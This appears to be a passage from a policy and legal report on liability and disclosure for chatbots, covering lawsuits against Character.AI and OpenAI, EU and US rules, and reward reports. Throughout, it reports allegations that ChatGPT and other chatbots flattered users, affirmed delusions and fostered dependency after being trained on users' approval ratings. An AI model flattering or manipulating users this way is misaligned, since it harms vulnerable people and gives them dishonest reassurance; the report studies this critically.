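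Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, so Character Technologies could still have raised the defence later. The defendants had compared the output with video game characters and social media, but in her view had not explained how the similarities mattered. She quoted Justice Barrett's question about algorithms that give each user whatever they predict the user will like, and thought Character.AI's output was closer to the output of those algorithms than to a person's decision to exclude a message.

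On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty because, by releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She rejected the argument that the company had taken Sewell into its care, as a hospital does with a patient. She also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm, because Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, which treated all users alike.

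In one of her less noticed claims, Garcia alleged that Character Technologies used Sewell's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data for its models. She called this unjust enrichment, meaning the company had unfairly kept a benefit he gave it. Conway let the claim proceed because she could not yet say that access to the app was adequate compensation for his data. But she rejected the argument that Google owed anything merely for gaining access to models trained on users' data, because that benefit was too indirect.

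The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury decided whether the app was defective. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Kentucky also sued Character Technologies in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state against an AI chatbot.

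### The ChatGPT cases in California

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of the Superior Court of California, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February to group 12 lawsuits against OpenAI under the number JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site. He put the cases on hold until a coordinating judge was appointed, and barred further argument until then about whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

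Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* calls the order a significant procedural development. Murphy found that the cases shared enough questions to be managed together, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective or whether it hurt anyone.

The federal ruling in the Soelberg case was also narrower than some headlines implied. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that his mother was spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank had sued in state court. Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the estate's case, arguing that it duplicated the state proceedings. The company also complained of forum shopping and a possible double recovery, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull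 plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He decided only that the state and federal cases could proceed at the same time, because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one.

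According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge wrote that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that leads to suicide but not to murder. OpenAI might also have known about one danger and not the other. If other judges agree, a plaintiff will need to show more than that OpenAI knew, in general terms, that its model flattered people.

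### What plaintiffs allege about training

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it and keeps suggesting new directions for the conversation, because longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. It also alleges that ChatGPT learns from these conversations by default. Together, the allegations describe a feedback loop in which users' behaviour improves a product that then keeps them talking. But in its account of the facts, the state never mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI says it used as a reward. Those ratings are the best public evidence that users' approval shaped the model.

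Florida instead describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. The public evidence better supports the claim that OpenAI rewarded approval and launched without checking for flattery. The difference may not matter in strict liability, since a product can be defective whatever its maker intended. It matters more for punitive damages, where plaintiffs might be able to prove that OpenAI ignored a known danger but not that it set out to make a chatbot that flattered users.

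The state also cites two measurements. In an analysis of 47,000 conversations, the *Washington Post* found that ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That proves little, because yes is the right answer to many questions. The other measurement concerns Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he had broken modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined his chat logs and found that 91% of ChatGPT's messages flattered him. This is much better evidence of what happened to Brooks, though it doesn't show why it happened. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that his breakdown was a foreseeable result of releasing an inadequately tested product.

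Lawyers for several plaintiffs alleged in a petition to the Superior Court of California that ChatGPT encouraged dependency through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also blamed its memory, humanlike manner, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". Like the social media plaintiffs, these plaintiffs will have to show that at least one of these features caused harm. OpenAI will probably argue that several of them are what make a chatbot useful.

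Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) shows how hard it can be for an outsider to prove anything about a model's training. A woman alleges that GPT-4o deepened her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to harass her. She has never had direct access to his chat logs, and relies on material he sent her and on changes in his behaviour. Her stronger claim may be that an OpenAI employee reviewed his account and restored it after an automated safety system had closed it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity.

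Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company wanted to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, this allegation may spare the states much of the difficulty of proving causation. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits on the same day, and expect those suits to join the California group.

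Investigators may get closer to the training records than the plaintiffs have. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several states had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in June and that the company promised to respond "constructively". New York's attorney general asked for documents on sycophancy. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, connects this request to the reward based on users' approval. That connection is the newsletter's inference, but records of how OpenAI chose and weighted the reward would help almost every plaintiff.

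### OpenAI's defences

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of it. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use, had been suicidal before he began using ChatGPT, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

The last point is relevant but helps OpenAI less than it seems to. The company had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A plaintiff could argue that a product which offers help 100 times and then stops is defective in the conversations where safeguards matter most. Misuse is also a weak defence when the company could have foreseen it, and OpenAI knew that distressed people confided in ChatGPT.

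OpenAI has a stronger argument where a user went on to commit a crime. A woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Much of what the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges about the gunman's conversations concerns requests for information, such as how his pistol worked, not flattery. A much franker chatbot might also have answered those questions.

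### A federal bill

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that a learned trait was a defect. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

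### The new European rules

The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It holds manufacturers strictly liable, and an AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer.

Information is still not a product, so European courts will face a problem much like Conway's. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that this bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare a single harmful reply to that advice. The comparison is less convincing for a tendency to flatter, which comes from the software and affects many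 replies.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias worried that nobody could be blamed for what a learning machine does. The directive largely avoids this problem by making the manufacturer pay whether or not anyone is to blame. A company would struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its assistant had learned to flatter from the injured user, unless that user was at fault.

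The old rules excused a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new rules remove that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Most chatbot companies can change their models at any time, so they keep this control long after launch. If an update makes a safe chatbot dangerously flattering, the developer is responsible for the new defect.

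An update or continued learning can also change a product so substantially that it legally becomes a new one. This will matter for chatbots available before 9 December 2026, which otherwise stay under the old rules. Roughly, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. Companies will probably argue that a slightly warmer tone does neither. A deployer that makes a substantial change outside the developer's control, for instance by retraining a model on its own customers' ratings, becomes liable as a manufacturer.

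European plaintiffs normally have less access to a company's documents than American plaintiffs do, and the directive narrows the gap. A plaintiff who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the plaintiff shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. When a trait came from several rewards, these rules could spare the plaintiff from reconstructing the training.

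The injuries covered include medically recognised damage to psychological health. That would include a diagnosed psychosis, but not the changes in Cheng and colleagues' participants, who became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise.

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a company's failure to look for the defect does not help it. The defence has almost no chance of succeeding for sycophancy, because tests for it have been published. It would be more plausible for behaviour as odd as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot, although the company could have discovered their cause in its own data.

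The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A man who put his savings into a hopeless invention because a chatbot called it inspired would have to rely on national law, which may require him to prove that the company was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

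## What the law makes companies disclose about what they optimise

People who sue over a chatbot usually have to fight for its training records after someone has been hurt. Disclosure laws could reveal some of those records earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. No law then required OpenAI to tell the public about it, and most newer laws would not either. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers to document their training objectives, but regulators have to request the documents and keep them confidential.

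### How platforms must explain their ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The rule covers all online platforms, not just the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023), except those run by small companies. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

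A platform doesn't have to describe every parameter, according to the law firm guide Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, and Article 27 doesn't ask for numbers. In the earlier ranking example, post A had the better chance of a like and post B the better chance of a comment. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment is worth $w$ points, the scores are:

$$A = 0.10 + 0.01w \qquad B = 0.04 + 0.03w$$

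Post B comes first only if $w$ is greater than 3. A platform could truthfully tell its users that comments count for more than likes whether $w$ was 2 or 30. Those weights put the posts in opposite orders, so the statement can't be used to predict a ranking, and nobody could show that it was misleading by pointing to one.

Article 27 would not have revealed OpenAI's reward either, because ChatGPT was writing replies, not recommending users' posts.

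### What the largest platforms must report

The final text of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) places further duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce the risks.

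An independent auditor checks compliance every year. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform must publish it along with the results of the risk assessment. It can remove confidential information from the public versions if it sends the complete versions to regulators. A platform could write a thorough assessment without disclosing any ranking weights, but the weights might appear in the supporting documents, which it must keep for at least three years.

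Regulators can ask for those documents and, under Article 40, can also make a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. In January 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. Such an order can help regulators investigate a trait nobody chose, because it can preserve evidence of who changed a weight and what they expected to happen.

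Article 40 also gives approved researchers access to data if they are studying these risks and will publish their results. A platform has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data. A national regulator then decides. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

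Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, so it can't use personal data to predict what someone will like. Users can't learn the main feed's objective from this version, but researchers can compare it with the main feed. Milli and colleagues used a similar second feed to measure how much anger Twitter's ranking promoted.

### The cases over addictive design

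*Regulating high-reach AI*, a 2024 study of the DSA, argues that the effect of the act's transparency rules depends on how oversight bodies use them. The Commission has since used companies' own risk assessments as evidence against them.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. It also said that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A company that trains its recommender on engagement is likely to have these figures already. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants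 to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue.

The Commission went further on 6 November, when it challenged TikTok's use of engagement. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, no EU regulator had done this to a major platform before. The officials objected that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the For You feed supplies. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but the Commission said the company's remedies didn't work well because tapping "not interested" stopped having an effect after a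 while.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. This makes sense for a feed that keeps showing distressing videos to someone who can't stop watching. It would not have stopped ChatGPT from flattering users, since a thumbs-up is also an explicit signal and people gave it to flattering replies.

Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, but an official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Regulators can therefore show that a feed is harmful without knowing its weights. They would still need the weights, or something close to them, to identify which decision caused the harm and to check whether the company had changed it.

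TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All these findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest the evidence before any fine. The public sees less of it than the companies do. A month after the February announcement, the Commission had not published the findings themselves, as Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted.

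The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" could be a serious weakness, because a platform might add one other signal, give it a tiny weight and claim to comply. A regulator would have to see the weights to prove otherwise.

Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the proposed KIDS Act would also cover AI companions and general chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither proposal is law yet.

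### Minnesota's weights and experiments

Minnesota requires platforms to tell the public more than the EU does. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act took effect on 1 July 2025 and applies to social media platforms with more than 10,000 monthly account holders in the state. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) gives the text before a 2026 amendment. Platforms must explain on their websites how they assess the quality of posts and users' stated preferences, and how they weight these assessments "in relation to other signals".

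The statute requires only an explanation, so a platform could say that quality counts for less than predicted engagement without giving a ratio that outsiders could test. It also doesn't require platforms to disclose how engagement signals compare with one another, so Facebook could have complied without revealing that a significant comment counted as much as 30 likes.

Minnesota's rule on experiments may be more useful. It requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions they tested. Martin reports that when TikTok tested changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If the Minnesota law had been in force, TikTok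 would have had to disclose that the experiment existed.

However, platforms only have to publish results on how people viewed or engaged with posts that users rated as high or low quality, posts that did or didn't match users' stated preferences, and posts that broke the platform's rules. Results about sleep or mental health would stay private.

Meta's tests of chatbots trained on heart reactions might also count as product experiments, since the chatbots ran inside its social apps. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update would not count, because ChatGPT was not a social media platform. Minnesota's attorney general enforces the law, and civil penalties are generally up to $25,000 per violation. According to the Minnesota House, a separate 2026 state law lets individuals sue over violations of rules on children's accounts, including a ban on infinite scrolling for users aged 15 or younger.

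### What the AI Act asks about objectives

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt. Under *Annex XI*, developers must record their key design choices, the reasons for them, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and how much the parameters matter. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, they must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning.

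A developer that took Annex XI seriously would write down that it rewards users' approval and explain why. But the annex never mentions rewards, weights or user signals, and it qualifies the requirement with "as applicable". The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the billions of numbers inside a model, so a developer could discuss those and leave out the few reward weights that shaped the model's character.

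The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a documentation form that developers can use. Signing the code is optional, as Crowell's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* explains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta refused but is still bound by Article 53 of the AI Act. The form's example of a training description says roughly that a model first learned to predict text and then learned from human preferences. OpenAI could have given that same description before and after it started rewarding its models for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

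Regulators can see these records only if they ask for them, and a regulator that doesn't already suspect a problem with a reward may have no reason to ask. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is "strictly necessary" for the regulator's task. Whoever receives the information must keep it confidential.

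Companies that build products on someone else's model receive a separate, shorter set of information under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*. It includes the model's intended tasks and training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for. A business that put GPT-4o into a counselling app would have no right under this rule to learn that OpenAI had rewarded the model for users' approval.

The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template for this summary, the developer states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model. A "yes" would at least show that users' behaviour played some part. The template doesn't require the developer to state whether that behaviour served as examples to imitate or as a reward.

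The timing would also have spared OpenAI. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so OpenAI had until August 2027 to document it, and it removed the model from ChatGPT long before then. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

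The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the wording of Annex XI on objectives unchanged. The amendments mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Those rules now start to apply in December 2027. Developers of high-risk systems must also document what they optimise for, under Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*. The European Parliament wanted to put the largest platforms' recommenders in the high-risk category, but negotiators dropped the idea before the act passed.

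### California and New York

Four state laws require AI companies to disclose something about their models or chatbots. None of them explicitly asks about the training objective.

| Law | Who must disclose what | To whom and when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The largest AI developers: how they manage catastrophic risks, and serious safety incidents | The public, by the time a new model launches; incidents go to the state, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
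| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: a summary of their training data | The public, before a release or substantial update | None stated in the law |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots: that users are talking to AI, and how the chatbot responds to suicidal users | Users and the public; yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
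| New York RAISE Act | The largest AI developers: broadly the same as SB 53 | The public, from January 2027; incidents go to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern disasters. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from a chatbot that flatters thousands of people into bad decisions, one at a time, would not count, however large the total.

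AB 2013 would have come closest to revealing the thumbs ratings. It covers fine-tuning as well as earlier training, and it requires developers to describe the types of labels in their datasets, which include a thumbs-up attached to a reply. It also applies to updates that materially change how a system performs, as the April 2025 update did. But the law took effect only in January 2026, and a developer could probably comply by saying that its data includes user feedback, without disclosing whether that feedback was used as a reward or how much it counted.

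SB 243 deals most directly with people's attachment to chatbots, but legislators removed the provision most relevant to engagement, which would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The version that passed requires operators to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break, but an operator can comply and still train its chatbot to make people come back.

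### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask companies for information that no disclosure statute requires. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they process users' inputs and generate replies, and how they test for harm before and after launch. A complete answer from OpenAI could well have revealed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training.

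The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A company that ignores such an order can face daily fines. The answers are mostly confidential, and the agency decides what to publish and when. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, almost four years later, a period in which some chatbots would go through dozens of updates.

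In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, as part of the investigation, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The reported subjects don't specifically include reward signals, but records about safety incidents might lead investigators to information about those signals.

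When an agency compels disclosure case by case, it can ask precise questions and follow up on evasive answers. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and other companies learn little about what they should be recording.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits American disclosure laws by restricting the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law that made large social media companies report to the state on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them.

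Courts are more lenient when a law requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own service. The weight a company gives a thumbs-up is a number, and reporting it seems much closer to listing an ingredient than to defining hate speech. The company's reasons for choosing that weight are more like an opinion. Minnesota's law requires both kinds of information, so a court might uphold the requirement to describe experiments but reject the requirement to disclose how platforms judge quality.

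An American version of the EU's risk assessments would be harder to defend in court. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online services report on the risk that their designs would expose children to harmful content, because this forced companies to give opinions about what was harmful. So a state that wants to know what a system optimises would be safer asking for the weights and test results than asking the company to judge its own product.

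Companies also argue that disclosure would give away trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. SB 53 avoids some of this conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe the kind of information removed and explain why.

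Companies that run recommenders have a legitimate reason to keep exact weights secret. If spammers knew that a comment counted as much as 30 likes, they would start arguments to get comments. But Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, so a large platform can evidently operate with its weights public. The argument for secrecy is weaker for chatbots, because no outside authors are competing for a place in the reply. A rival might learn something from a reward weight, but it could do little with it without the developer's data and reward model.

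## Proposals to document training objectives

Most disclosure laws give companies little guidance on how to describe a training objective. Researchers have proposed more detailed formats, and X now publishes the weights it uses to rank its feed. Chatbot developers disclose very little about what they reward in training, though they say a lot about how their models should behave.

### From model cards to reward reports

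The best-known format is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wanted the cards to let people compare models by how fairly they treat different groups as well as by overall accuracy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists a card's nine sections, which cover the model's purpose, its training and test data, its performance, and any ethical concerns or warnings for buyers. A hospital choosing software to detect skin cancer, for example, could check whether it misses more cancers on dark skin.

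Model cards work well while the software stays the same. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that for a system that keeps learning, even a new card with every update would not be enough. The cards would show what the model was like on various dates, but not why the developers chose to optimise one thing over another, what they expected to happen, or what evidence would have changed their minds. Outsiders may not even notice an update, because the interface stays the same while the model behind it changes, as happened with the several successive models named "GPT-4o".

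Gilbert and colleagues also point out that a system can change the world it learns from. People who have grown used to a warm chatbot may rate a frank one lower than they would have before. The same reward weights would then produce a different model, so a developer needs to revisit its records even if the objective hasn't changed.

An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the reward report as a companion to existing datasheets, which describe the data, and model cards, which describe the model. The reward report describes what the system optimises. The paper proposed it mainly as a document to complete before deployment, and Gilbert and colleagues turned it into one that developers keep updating afterwards.

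### What a reward report contains

The template has six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. Under optimisation intent, developers list every metric in the reward and explain why they chose it. They also list metrics they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. This second list matters for cases like OpenAI's April 2025 update, where daily return rates may have helped the HH version win even if no reward signal measured them. Another field covers metrics developers monitor but deliberately don't reward.

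Developers use the implementation section to explain how they scaled the rewards relative to one another and which data they filtered or discarded. Cursor's engineers would have had to record there that they were discarding broken tool calls, and someone might have asked what the model would learn from that. In the evaluation section, developers can describe how the system would have behaved under other settings and anything unexpected since launch.

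A reward report differs from a model card mainly in its maintenance section. There, developers state how often they will revisit the report and which events would make them do so sooner, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the right to request an audit. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

Gilbert and colleagues make the system's designers responsible for this documentation and let them choose the schedule as long as they justify it. The designers know the most about the system, but their own choices are in question. The right to demand an audit reduces this conflict of interest a little, if somebody outside the company holds that right.

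Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve using feedback from users. Meta had already published model cards and the underlying language model. The researchers worked with Meta's team on a reward report that raised further questions, such as whether Meta counted long conversations as a success, how often it would retrain the model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto the chatbot's operation.

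### What chatbot developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, both describe how a model should behave and discourage flattery. These documents are useful because critics can point out where a model behaves differently from what its developer promised, as Fortune did in April 2025.

Behaviour guidelines reveal much less about training. OpenAI writes that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The public can read the Spec but can't see how much weight it gets relative to users' approval. In the earlier example of a weak business plan, raising the weight on approval from 0.2 to 0.4 made the flattering reply win. A company could make that change without changing its behaviour guidelines. OpenAI concedes that "stating our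 goals isn't enough on its own" and that it also needs strong tests to support those goals.

OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, with its big launches. The April update was not a big launch, and OpenAI admitted that it gave too little detail about such changes in its release notes and promised to correct this. A developer can therefore change a model's character in a routine update without publishing any document that mentions a reward.

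*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers rewrote many of the criteria, which may explain part of the fall, but they also found companies withholding information that they had previously disclosed.

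The index gives credit for describing the learning objective of each training stage, naming the main sources of user data, and keeping a changelog. But a company can also meet the criterion on objectives by clearly describing the nature of an update, so it could probably say that it had trained the model on users' feedback without stating how much weight that feedback was given. The index also found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. This is unfortunate because consumer companies have the most user reactions to train on.

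### X's ranking code and "Better Feeds"

Twitter first published part of its ranking code in 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but Twitter did disclose weights for different kinds of engagement. A reply was worth as much as 27 retweets, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the weights file once and that platforms tend to adjust such weights often.

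When X released the code for its new feed in January 2026, it withheld the weights "for security reasons" and also left out the trained model and any information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use the code for an audit. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argued that earlier versions had shown some of X's preferences directly, but the new one left the selection to a trained model.

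X went much further on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the new release included the weights and a ranking system that outsiders could run themselves. Anyone can now follow the changes. According to Mick's reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a guide for people who want more reach on X, a predicted "not interested" lowered a post's score by 43.2 points in August and by 55.72 points after the latest of four increases. A predicted like added 0.708 points, so a "not interested" predicted with certainty would cancel nearly 79 likes predicted with certainty.

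This is a remarkably detailed public history of what a large feed optimises. But Mick gives no explanation from X for the increases, and the numbers don't show who approved them or what tests they relied on. Outsiders also can't be sure that X runs the code it publishes. Mick found that one switch was missing from the public files, so he couldn't confirm whether a new penalty was active. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who controls X, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the public code matches the running system.

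In *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) asks platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge the teams that design their recommenders, information that no ranking code contains. A team judged by daily use has a reason to keep choosing weights that raise it, whatever the company's stated values. KGI's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* asks for a complete list of weights for the system as a whole, though not for each user. It notes that the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act found that platforms interpreted the definitions very differently.

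KGI also wants platforms to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. This could reveal harm that develops too slowly for a week-long test to detect. But platforms would need to give the exempted users any safety fixes, or those users would stay exposed to a known danger, as happened in the TikTok test that included Chase Nasca.

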